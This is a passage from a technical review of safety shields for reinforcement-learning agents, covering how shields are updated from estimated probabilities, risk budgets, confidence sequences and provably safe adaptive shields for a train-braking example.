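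Step 2 remedies this by drawing the random action from the full set of actions, including those that the shield blocks. When Brorholt and colleagues limited random actions to the allowed ones, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in two the restriction kept the agent from finding better ones.

The remedy gives up a shield's main benefit, guaranteed safety, during training. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the agent acts without the shield five times on average in an episode of 100 steps, and the probability that it never does so is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Many of these random draws are harmless because they select an allowed action or happen far from any danger, but the agent can also draw the worst possible action at the edge of a cliff. Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations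 are unavoidable and aim to keep their number low. For later work, they suggest steering random actions towards what the agent has seldom tried, and starting with an optimistic shield that becomes stricter over time.

### Five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

- Aircraft: a plane must keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
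- Antlion: an ant has to get around a predator to reach a goal, and it slips towards the predator more often the closer it is.
- Sinkholes: the agent chooses among goals of different value, with holes in between.
- Crossroads: the agent picks one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other pays more but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state.
- Gravity: the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, where the later checkpoints are riskier.

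The experiments compared an agent using the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent and with one using an "oracle" shield, computed from the true probabilities. All three agents lost reward for violations during training.

This penalty was not enough to make the unshielded agent safe. In crossroads, it learned to take the risky road, and its final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. The adaptive shield lowered this to 0.0%, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In gravity, the unshielded policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes and earned 30.35. With the oracle, the policy was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes and earned 19.86. With the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in 3.9% but earned only 8.27, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle.

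The result in crossroads depends on the shield's horizon, which is how many steps ahead it looks. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent again took the risky road, and the unsafe share was 40.1%, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps, the unsafe share dropped to zero. In gravity, the unsafe share fell gradually, from 47.1% with a horizon of 6 steps to 13.2% with 50 and 1.5% with 200, while the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. More data would not have made up for too short a horizon.

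The first update, after 1,000 episodes, caused a temporary fall in reward in antlion, sinkholes and gravity. Until then, the robust shield had mostly used its fallback, because with no data every action looked too dangerous. The fallback allows any action within $\kappa$ of the best, so if all actions look equally bad, it allows them all. The first data then change the shield drastically, and actions that the agent's policy relied on may no longer be available. The reward recovered as the policy adapted.

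That update also improved the estimated probabilities the most. Later updates mainly refined the estimates for transitions the agent used often. In all environments except aircraft, one or two updates were usually enough for the shield to find actions that met the threshold. Shields based on Hoeffding's intervals sometimes never found such actions, because they need more data.

The choice of estimator also affected how far agents explored. In an antlion run of 10,000 episodes, agents whose shields used either kind of interval found narrow paths to the goal, while the agent whose shield used point estimates almost never left the area around the start.

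### Why robust shields were not always safer

Brorholt and colleagues report that robust estimates did not lead to safer policies than optimistic ones in the aircraft environment, even though a robust shield assumes the worst. With the default robust shield, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold.

Their explanation is that the agent finds an imperfect route early and uses it often. The intervals along this route narrow, while those elsewhere stay wide. The familiar route then looks safer than the alternatives, and the shield keeps the agent on it.

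Suppose the agent has taken route A 2,000 times, with an estimated risk of 8%, and route B only 20 times, with an estimated risk of 2%. With the Hoeffding margins from the slippery tile, the worst-case risk is 13% for A and 52% for B. Both exceed a 5% threshold, so the robust shield uses its fallback and allows only A. An optimistic shield uses the best case, which is 3% for A and 0% for B, so it allows both. The agent can then try B, and if that route is dangerous, B's estimated risk will soon rise.

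Here, the fallback makes the shield's caution persist. In the aircraft task, the shield used the fallback most of the time, because the other plane moves at random and takes more data to learn about than a stationary hazard. A robust shield is a safe choice if some well-explored action meets the threshold. If none does, it favours the action with the most data, which may not be the one with the lowest risk.

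### How often to update

Brorholt and colleagues varied $u$, the number of episodes between updates. Each cell in the table below shows the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes.

| Environment | u = 250 | u = 500 | u = 1,000 | u = 1,500 | u = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.81; 7.8% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.17; 3.7% | 6.06; 4.0% |
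| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 54.40; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 11.02; 3.5% | 12.92; 8.2% |

No update frequency is best in every environment. In antlion, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and more than doubled the share of unsafe episodes. In sinkholes, frequent updates raised the reward considerably but also led to somewhat more violations. In gravity, they made the agent perfectly safe but left it able to do almost nothing useful, and its reward was below zero.

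The harm in antlion and aircraft probably occurs because an early update is based on little data and commits the agent to whatever route it happens to have explored. The experiment cannot confirm this because $u$ determines both when the first update happens and how often later ones follow. Fixing the first update at episode 1,000 and varying only the later ones would separate the two effects.

The schedule could also depend on the data instead of elapsed time. When Suilen and colleagues learn an MDP, they re-estimate it as soon as the count for any action or transition has doubled. Updates are therefore frequent at first and become rarer as each new observation changes the estimates less. Brorholt and colleagues did not try such a rule for shields.

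### When the probabilities themselves change

All of this assumes that the true probabilities stay the same. If they change, old data become misleading, and a program that weights all its observations equally will adjust its estimates slowly. Hoeffding's guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that all observations come from one distribution.

Suilen and colleagues adapt linearly updated intervals to this case by capping the weight of the old interval, so that new data always have some influence. They tested this method, without a shield, on a chain of 30 states in which each action either advances the agent or sends it back to the start. Partway through, they swapped the probabilities so that the best action became the wrong one. Of the methods tested, only the capped intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the change, and a lower cap made them adapt faster.

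In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), Pranger, Bloem and colleagues had already built shields for changing environments, using traffic lights as their example. A state in their model consists of the number of cars waiting on each of the four roads at a junction and the light controller's current command. The shield can pass on the command or override it. The controller's behaviour is part of the environment, so the program estimates both how likely each command is and how the queues will change.

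For every state and action, the program keeps a count for each possible next state, initially 1. After each observation, it multiplies these counts by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 and then adds 1 to the count of the state that occurred. The estimated probability of a next state is its count divided by the total. In an example by Pranger and colleagues, each of four queues can shrink by one car, stay the same or grow by one, and the controller can issue one of two commands, so there are $3^4 \times 2 = 162$ possible next states. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a single observation raises the estimate for the observed state to about 1.3% and lowers the others to about 0.6%.

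The factor $\lambda$ determines how quickly old observations lose weight. After many observations the total count settles near $1/(1-\lambda)$, so with $\lambda = 0.9$ the estimate is based on the equivalent of 10 observations. Pranger and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.3$ in their main experiments, which gives the equivalent of 1.4 observations, and the latest observation makes up 70% of a frequently updated estimate. Such an estimate follows changes almost immediately but keeps fluctuating. They report that other values of $\lambda$ made little difference to waiting times.

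Queues can grow without limit, so the program treats all queues above a cut-off as equally long. Every 500 seconds of simulated time, it raises the cut-off if longer queues have appeared, computes a new shield from the current estimates and starts using it immediately. These updates are practical because the computation is fast. With a cut-off of 9, it took 0.16 seconds, compared with 632 seconds for an earlier method that treated the controller as an opponent and therefore had to solve a game. Pranger and colleagues also propose skipping updates when a statistical test finds no change in the average queue lengths.

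In the main experiment, traffic at a junction was evenly spread for 500 seconds, after which 65% of all cars arrived on the same road. Without a shield, the lights kept switching at fixed intervals and long queues built up. With a shield, the total waiting time fell by orders of magnitude. Each override carried a penalty, and when the penalty was high, the shield hardly intervened at first. The model's initial cut-off limited the difference between queues to 3 cars, so an override with a high penalty was seldom worthwhile. After several updates had raised the cut-off, all the shields performed equally well. The results were similar at six junctions in a simulation of Helsinki with a blocked highway.

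The benefit of updating is harder to judge because the graphs compare adaptive shields only with no shield, not with a shield computed once. The shields with heavily penalized overrides started slowly, which suggests that raising the cut-off mattered, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of re-estimating the probabilities.

The shields also pursue a different aim from those of Brorholt and colleagues. They minimise the long-run average of

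$$\gamma c_1 + (1-\gamma) c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the difference between the longest queues in the two directions, $c_2$ is the cost of overriding the controller, and $\gamma$ sets their relative importance. Deixelberger (2021), in *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding*, a master's thesis on the software behind the experiments, calls them optimal shields to distinguish them from safety shields, since they block actions that harm performance. The controllers in the experiments were ordinary fixed-time traffic lights, and Pranger and colleagues left tests with learning agents to future work.

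Pranger and colleagues describe their shields as optimal with respect to "our knowledge of the environment". That knowledge consists of the latest estimates and the current cut-off, and both may be wrong. Even with a perfect model, optimality would not limit the probability of an accident, because the optimal shield lets a command through if the penalty for overriding it exceeds the expected harm.

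## What can be guaranteed when the probabilities are estimates

None of the shields that re-estimate probabilities during training limits the chance of an accident over a whole run. They check each state separately, so small risks can add up, and they calculate these risks from estimates that may be wrong. Two papers from 2026 address parts of this problem. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues limit the total risk when the probabilities are known exactly. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues limit it when the probabilities are known only to lie within intervals.

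### How risk adds up along a run

Heck and colleagues use a small MDP in which the agent takes three steps. At each of the first two, it chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk of disaster. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk. The specification allows a total risk of 20%.

One risky action is acceptable because the total risk is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%, but a second raises it to $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%. A shield that checks each state separately allows both, as in the earlier chain of risky actions, because at each step the risk ahead is only 19% if the agent acts safely afterwards.

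The limit applies to all runs from the start, including the 10% that have already ended in disaster. The shield should therefore allow the risky action at the second step only if the agent chose the harmless one at the first. The state doesn't contain this information, so the shield has to keep a record of the run.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Even a complete record is not enough to allow everything that is safe. Heck and colleagues prove this with an MDP in which the probability of disaster may not exceed 50%. Chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has one harmless action and one that is certain to cause a disaster.

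An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the two rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both has a total risk of 100% and exceeds the limit. If the shield blocks the disastrous action in the left room, it interferes with an agent that may have been within the limit. If the shield allows the action there, it must block it in the right room, and then it interferes with an agent that would choose disaster only in the right room. A single run passes through only one room, so it can't show which kind of agent is being shielded.

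The proof extends to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The conflict disappears when the limit is 0, which is why classical shields can be both safe and as permissive as possible.

A shield must therefore make an assumption about what the agent would have done elsewhere. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes the safest possible behaviour on every path not taken. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, it keeps a running total of

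$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

where $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable probability of disaster from state $s_k$, $Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k)$ is the lowest achievable after action $a_k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path that led to $s_k$. The shield allows an action if the total stays within the difference between the limit and $V_{\min}$ at the start.

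In the three-step example, this difference is 0.1. The first risky action adds 0.09, so the shield allows it. A second would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$ and take the total over the allowance, so the shield blocks it. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it can allow unsafe ones, and in the example with the rooms it allows disaster in both.

The pessimistic shield assumes the agent will behave as dangerously as possible elsewhere and allows risky actions only after the agent has made enough safe choices. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it blocks the disastrous action in both rooms. In the three-step example, it blocks a risky first action because the agent might take another risk later.

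### Building a permissive shield step by step

Some shields between these extremes are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. Heck and colleagues call these shields saturated and prove that at least one exists for every MDP and every limit. There are usually many. In the example with the rooms, one allows disaster only on the left and another only on the right.

The existence proof doesn't provide a general way to compute a saturated shield, so Heck and colleagues approach one in small steps. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's earlier runs. Each entry contains a history and the choice the agent made after it. The program adds this choice to the shield, computes the risk of the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow, and removes the choice if that risk exceeds the limit. The order matters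 because keeping an unimportant choice early in the log can leave too little room under the limit for a more useful one later.

The program can also do this while the agent is running, as long as it installs the new shield between episodes, so that every episode runs under a single safe shield. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on.

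Updating at every step would avoid this delay, but Heck and colleagues show that it can break the guarantee. Suppose the agent enters the left room and proposes an action that leads to disaster. The program checks whether it can add this action to the shield, calculates a total risk of 50% and allows it. If chance had sent the agent to the right room instead, the program would have allowed the same action there. Disaster is therefore certain, even though the shield in force at each moment is safe.

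The experiments used a corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries and a power-management problem. The table below gives the probability of disaster, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The "local" shield checks each state separately and allows a fixed increase in risk. The "log" shields use a million recorded steps, and the "no history" shields base their decisions only on the current state.

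| Task and agent | Limit | Safest actions only | Local | Updated between episodes | Log | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10.0%; 20% | 10.0%; 20% | 0%; 2% |
| Power management, greedy | 1% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 1.0%; 79% | 1.0%; 79% | 0.9%; 79% |
| Smaller drone task, greedy | 20% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 20.0%; 66% | 5.4%; 24% |
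| Smaller drone task, random | 20% | 0%; 72% | 5.2%; 84% | 0%; 72% | 0%; 72% | 2.7%; 81% |

In power management, the local shield allowed a risk of almost 48% when the limit was 1%. The shields built step by step kept to the limits and, with the greedy agents, which ignore safety, were more permissive than the shield that allows only the safest actions. They had no such advantage with the random agent in the drone task, probably because it rarely repeats a history. The shield without history was more permissive there, since a choice it has accepted in a state applies however the agent reached that state.

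The additional computation was manageable. The slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. But all these results depend on exact transition probabilities.

### A shield for a range of possible models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the exact probabilities with intervals, which the program learns from a simulator before training. The shield computed from these intervals stays fixed while the agent trains.

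The shield gives the agent a risk budget, which starts at the limit $p$. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state. The choice is allowed if

$$\max_T \sum_{s'} T(s')\,v(s') \le y$$

where $y$ is the current budget and the maximum is over all transition probabilities within the intervals. Each $v(s')$ must also be at least the lowest risk that the agent can be sure to achieve from $s'$ under the worst probabilities. A state that already violates the rule needs a budget of 1.

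In the three-step example, with known probabilities, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. Taking the risky action first uses 0.1 for the probability of immediate disaster, which leaves $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$ for the next state. Another risky action there would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the first action is harmless instead, the agent still has 0.2 and may take the risky action next.

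Budgets also solve the problem of the two rooms. The agent has to divide its budget before chance picks a room, for example by assigning 1 to the left and 0 to the right, so it commits to a plan for the room it won't enter. The shields of Heck and colleagues don't receive this information, so their impossibility result doesn't apply. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy obeying their shield is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. Under mild conditions, the agent can also do as well under the shield as with any policy that is safe for all these probabilities.

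For the safety guarantee to hold in the real environment, the intervals must contain the true probabilities. The program uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If each interval is allowed an error probability of $\tau$ and there are $\psi$ transitions, all intervals are correct at once with probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$. The main theorem is that, with at least this confidence, every policy that obeys the shield violates the rule with probability at most $p$ in the true MDP.

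A 95% confidence level means there is at most a 5% chance that the samples were misleading. If they were not, $p = 0.05$ means that at most 5% of episodes violate the rule on average, which still allows 50 violations in 1,000 episodes.

A further theorem limits how much reward the shield costs. If rewards are between $-Z$ and $Z$, and the program computes the shield's risk values exactly, the loss compared with the best safe policy is at most

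$$\frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\,\min_T\left(\gamma^T + \frac{T\eta+\Delta}{\kappa+T\eta+\Delta}\right)$$

Here $T$ is a number of steps, $\eta$ is the largest distance between the true transition probabilities and any that the intervals allow, and $\Delta$ is the largest resulting error in the lowest achievable risk. The margin $\kappa$ is how far some policy stays below the limit even in the worst case. More data reduces $\eta$ and $\Delta$, which reduces the loss.

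The bound is very loose, however. The factor in front is already the largest possible difference in reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, reducing the bracketed expression to 0.2 would require an $\eta$ of about 0.00003, which would take billions of samples per action.

### When the graph is unknown too

The theorem applies only if the model includes every possible transition. Even if a robot has gone from the hall to the corridor 1,000 times and never anywhere else, there could still be a small chance that it falls down the stairs. No amount of data can rule this out without a further assumption.

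Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume a known minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every possible transition. Once the lower bounds for the observed next states add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, any other next state would have a probability below $p_{\min}$, so the program can exclude it at the chosen confidence. Suppose $p_{\min}$ is 5% and $\tau$ is 0.01%. If the robot reaches the corridor every time, the lower bound for that transition passes 95% after 194 tries, and the program can then exclude the stairs.

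Without the graph, the program also has to divide the accepted error among all $|S|^2|A|$ conceivable transitions. Someone has to supply $p_{\min}$, and the program may wrongly exclude a transition that is less probable than that.

### Four shields compared

The experiments compared a shield computed from the true probabilities, one computed from point estimates, and the robust shield with and without a known graph. They used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game. The program drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action, and the robust shields had an overall confidence of 95%.

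The shield's model can leave out details of the environment that don't affect safety, so they don't have to be learned. In Pac-Man, for example, the model omits the coins, which can be in 28 cells, because they don't affect whether the ghost catches the player. The resulting model has 4,624 states.

Both robust shields met the required safety level in every setting where the program could build them. The shield based on point estimates often missed it with small and moderate samples, although it frequently earned high rewards. With few samples, the robust shields were safer than necessary and earned less. As the samples grew, their rewards came close to those earned with the true probabilities.

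In the Pac-Man version where the player can slip, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could satisfy the limit. When the graph was unknown, the program also needed a minimum number of samples to identify the transitions.

The safety tests were fairly weak. Four of the six tasks required the agent to obey the rule in only 50% of episodes. One required 99%, but each measurement used only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes will complete 15 without a failure almost half the time. The main evidence for the stricter limits is the theorem. The point-estimate shield's failures are more informative than these tests because they show that ignoring the uncertainty had consequences in practice.

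### Recomputing the shield many times

The 95% confidence applies to one model, learned once. Each time the program learns a new model and recomputes the shield, there is another chance of error, and one bad model can make the shield unsafe until the next update.

Suppose a program makes ten estimates and accepts a 10% chance of error for each. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of these chances, which is 100%. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, though an error isn't certain. If the errors were independent, the probability would be about 65%, but the estimates share data, so that figure isn't reliable.

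The program can restore the guarantee by accepting only a 1% chance of error for each estimate, which widens the intervals only slightly. Suppose the accepted error is split equally among 1,000 transitions, and the agent has tried the action leading to one of them 1,000 times. With $n$ tries and an accepted error of $d$ per transition, the Hoeffding margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2/d)/(2n)}$. For a single model, $d = 0.1/1{,}000 = 0.0001$ and the margin is 0.070. For ten models, $d = 0.01/1{,}000 = 0.00001$ and the margin is 0.078. The interval is only 11% wider, even though $d$ is ten times smaller, because $d$ appears inside a logarithm.

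Brorholt and colleagues divide their 10% error probability among the transitions but not among the updates, so even their Hoeffding intervals give no guarantee for a whole training run.

If the number of updates is unknown, the program can use ever smaller shares that add up to the total. With a total of 10%, the $k$-th update could receive $10\%/(k(k+1))$, which is 5% for the first and 1.7% for the second. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses such a series to get a bound that holds at every sample size.

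### When the agent determines the sample size

Dividing the error among updates is not enough, because Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the number of observations $n$ is fixed in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can fix $n$ because they draw samples from a simulator. When a shield changes during training, $n$ depends on the agent's choices and on the shield, and both depend on earlier observations.

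If the program blocks an action when its first few tries go badly, the agent collects no more data on that action, so an estimate skewed by bad luck can't be corrected. If the first tries go well, the agent keeps trying the action and the estimate improves. The number of observations therefore depends on their outcomes. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes the same problem in ordinary statistics, where researchers look at their data to decide when to stop collecting them.

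A confidence sequence avoids this. It provides an interval $C_n$ for every number of observations, such that

$$\Pr(\text{the true value lies in } C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

An ordinary confidence interval gives this guarantee for only one $n$. In a confidence sequence, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so it doesn't matter how the program chooses $n$. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this definition is equivalent to requiring that the interval at any random time, even one that depends on the data, be correct with the same probability.

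Confidence sequences suit an MDP because the environment draws the next state from the same distribution each time the agent tries an action in a given state, no matter when the agent chooses to try it. The program can therefore treat the outcomes of successive tries as one series and use it to build a confidence sequence for each transition. The error probability accepted for each transition then covers any number of updates.

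For values between 0 and 1, one of the formulas by Howard and colleagues gives a margin of

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{n}}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, this half-width is 0.086, compared with 0.070 for a single estimate and 0.078 for ten. Dividing the error probability equally among the updates would give a wider interval once there are more than about 155 of them.

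Reinforcement-learning theory already uses a related method. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) builds sets of possible transition probabilities from the agent's visit counts. With high probability, these sets contain the true probabilities in all episodes at once. The number of episodes appears inside a logarithm in the formula for the sets' width, so a long training run widens them only slightly.

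A program could combine such intervals with the risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues and install each new shield between episodes. With the chosen confidence, every shield would then limit the risk of the episodes in which it is used. Since the intervals are all correct at once with that confidence, the program could also keep only the overlap of all intervals so far. The intervals would then never widen, and the worst case could not get worse. Neither of the two shielding papers takes this step, and it would still require the environment's probabilities to stay fixed.

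The program would also need a safe way to begin. Before the first observation, the intervals allow almost any probability, so the program may be unable to build a shield that meets the limit, as happened in Pac-Man with small samples. The fallback of Brorholt and colleagues would keep the agent moving, but without the guarantee. To have the guarantee from the first episode, the program needs earlier data, a simulator or some actions already known to be safe.

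## Proving in advance that better knowledge is safe to use

A shield can protect an agent from its first step onward only if someone already knows a safe way to act. For a train, that is usually braking. Engineers may not know exactly how strong the brakes are, but they can often name a deceleration that the brakes are certain to reach. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent) builds shields from such cautious bounds and tightens the bounds as the agent collects measurements.

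In these methods, an expert writes the shield before training as a formula with symbols for the bounds, and proves that the formula keeps the agent safe for any bounds that are true of the real system. During training, the program only inserts new numbers into the formula, rather than computing a new shield for each update.

### A train that must stop in time

A train at position $x$ with speed $v$ has to stop before a point $e$. If it can slow down by at least $b$ metres per second every second, its braking distance is at most

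$$\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 400 m for $b = 0.5$ and 200 m for $b = 1$. With 300 m of track left, the train may be unable to stop in time under the first bound but is safe under the second.

The agent chooses a new action at least every $T$ seconds, a period called a control cycle. The shield always allows full braking. It allows acceleration at rate $A$ only if the train could accelerate for a whole cycle and still have room to stop:

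$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} \le e$$

With $A = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, a train at 20 m/s needs about 441 m of free track ahead to accelerate safely if $b = 0.5$, but only 230 m if $b = 1$. Better knowledge of the brakes therefore lets the train accelerate with less free track ahead.

In one version of the example, the agent commands an acceleration $u$ and the train actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ is how strongly the train responds and $\varphi$ is a constant disturbance. Both are unknown, so the shield relies on a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\overline{\varphi}$. If the strongest braking command has magnitude $B$, applying it is certain to slow the train at a rate of at least $b = \underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi}$. With $B = 1.2$, $\underline{\theta} = 0.75$ and $\overline{\varphi} = 0.4$, $b$ is 0.5. If measurements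 improve the bounds to $\underline{\theta} = 0.9$ and $\overline{\varphi} = 0.08$, $b$ rises to 1.

Positions and speeds are continuous, so the safe states can't all be listed in a finite table, as they are in shields computed from games. Feng and colleagues instead use differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control motion described by differential equations, and check their proofs with a proof assistant called KeYmaera X. They describe an earlier adaptive shield by Fulton and Platzer that started from a finite list of possible models and discarded those that observations contradicted. By contrast, a formula with symbolic bounds covers infinitely many models at once.

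### What the expert has to prove

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and stays true as long as the shield is in force. It has the same role as the winning region. For the train, the invariant is $x + v^2/2b \le e$, which means the train can still stop in time. The expert has to prove four things about the invariant.

1. It implies safety. The braking distance is never negative, so if the invariant holds, the train has not passed $e$.
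2. It survives every allowed action and the motion that follows.
3. It always leaves the agent an allowed action. For the train, this is full braking.
4. It can only become more permissive as the bounds tighten.

The second condition is easy to prove for full braking. If the train actually slows at a rate $r \ge b$, its position grows by $v$ metres per second, while $v^2/2b$ shrinks by $vr/b$ per second, which is at least $v$, so their sum never grows. For acceleration, the shield's formula directly checks that the invariant will still hold at the end of the cycle.

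Updates are safe because tighter bounds are required to permit more. When the program replaces $b = 0.5$ with $b = 1$, every state that satisfied the old invariant also satisfies the new one, so the update can't leave the agent, as it left the submarine, in a state that is lost under the new shield.

A shield could violate this requirement even though the knowledge it relies on improves. Suppose a designer used the midpoint of the known range as the braking rate. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, the midpoint is 1, and a train at 20 m/s may come within 200 m of $e$. If new measurements narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.7, the midpoint drops to 0.6 and the braking distance grows to 333 m. A train with 300 m left would then have no safe action. The invariant of Feng and colleagues uses the lower end of the range, which cannot fall as the range narrows.

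The program also ignores any new bound that is looser than the current one, so an update can never remove an action that was previously safe in the same state. The shields of Brorholt and colleagues do not have this property.

### If the brakes wear

All of this assumes that the unknown braking rate stays the same. Suppose the program has correctly established that $b$ is at least 1, and the brakes then wear until they achieve only 0.7. At 20 m/s, the shield lets the train get as close as 220 m to $e$ before braking, because it calculates a braking distance of 200 m. The real distance is now 286 m, so the train passes $e$ at almost 10 m/s.

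New measurements of the worn brakes would give a looser bound, which the program would discard. Even if the program accepted the bound, the train might already be too close to stop. A shield for worn brakes needs a safe set that can shrink, and proving that it can shrink safely requires a different argument.

The method can handle a changing quantity if the expert can bound how fast it changes. Feng and colleagues show this with a train on hilly track, where the slope adds an unknown acceleration $f(x)$ at position $x$. The expert supplies a maximum $F$ for this acceleration and a limit $k$ on how much it can change per metre. Measurements then give an upper bound $y$ on $f$ at the train's current position.

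One of the experiments uses $B = 4$, $F = 3$ and $k = 0.0025$. With these values, the shield computes the braking distance of a train at 30 m/s with $y = 0$ in two passes. The first pass assumes the worst possible slope, on which the train would slow at a rate of $4 - 3 = 1$ and stop within 450 m. Over that distance, $f$ can rise by at most $450 \times 0.0025 = 1.125$. The second pass therefore has the train slowing at a rate of at least $4 - 1.125 = 2.875$ and stopping within 157 m, almost two thirds less than without the local bound.

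As the train moves, $y$ has to grow by $k$ for every metre travelled, because the slope ahead may be worse. The train can still brake safely because the invariant already allows for this growth. While the train brakes, its worst-case braking distance $d$ shrinks by at least one metre for every metre travelled, so $y + kd$ never grows. This was the hardest part of the proof for the train. An expert could treat brake wear similarly, by modelling the braking rate as an unknown function of time and limiting how fast it can fall, but would have to do so before training.

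### From noisy measurements to a bound

Measurements contain noise, so a single reading does not give a certain bound. Feng and colleagues assume that the type of noise is known, for example a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The program combines several readings $\omega_i$, taken at positions $x_i$, with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

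$$f(x) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k|x - x_i|\big) + \sigma z_\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The term $k|x-x_i|$ allows for a change in the slope since the reading. The last term allows for noise. In it, $z_\varepsilon$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$, which is about 5.6 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$.

The best weights depend on the track and the sensor. With $\sigma = 1$ and $k = 0.00001$, it is best to average many readings. One reading has a noise margin of 5.6 m/s², which is useless if the expert already knows that the slope adds at most 2.5. Averaging 25 readings reduces the margin to 1.1, and a reading from 100 m back adds only 0.001 for distance. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and $k = 0.002$, it is best to rely on the latest reading, because its noise margin is only 0.006, while a reading from 100 m back adds 0.2 for distance.

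The expert has to prove that each rule for deriving a bound is correct. For the slope, this means proving that $f(x)$ is at most the reading plus $k$ times the distance plus the noise. The proof treats the noise as an ordinary unknown number, so it involves no probability. The program then adds the noise margin automatically.

### The safety budget

Any bound inferred from noisy readings may be wrong with probability up to the $\varepsilon$ chosen for it. The program therefore keeps a safety budget, which starts at the total probability of failure the designers accept, for example one in a million. Each inference subtracts its $\varepsilon$ from the budget, even if the resulting bound is no tighter than the current one. If an inference's $\varepsilon$ is larger than the remaining budget, the program skips that inference.

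When the noise is normally distributed, a stricter error budget requires only a slightly wider noise margin. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-8}$ widens the margin by about 8%. Reusing an existing bound takes nothing more from the budget, because the program has already counted the chance that the bound is wrong.

The agent's inference policy determines when to use the budget, how much of it to use and how to weight the readings. Designers can write this policy by hand or let the agent learn it. A bad inference policy wastes the budget and leaves the shield too cautious, but it cannot make the total probability of error exceed the budget.

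The main theorem assumes that the initial state satisfies the invariant, the initial bounds are true, and the environment behaves as the model describes. If the initial budget is $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the agent never violates the safety condition, however long it runs and whatever actions it proposes. The proof shows that if all bounds are true during a control cycle, the invariant still holds after it. The probability that a bound becomes false during a cycle is at most the part of the budget used in that cycle. These parts add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so by the union bound, the probability that any bound ever becomes false is at most $\varepsilon$.

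This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the risk of each step or episode, because it covers the whole of training. It applies to a single environment whose unknowns stay fixed. If the agent trains in a new environment in every episode, the program resets the bounds and sets a new budget each time, so the budgets add up. With a budget of $10^{-7}$ per episode, the total failure probability over 4,000 episodes is at most 0.04%.

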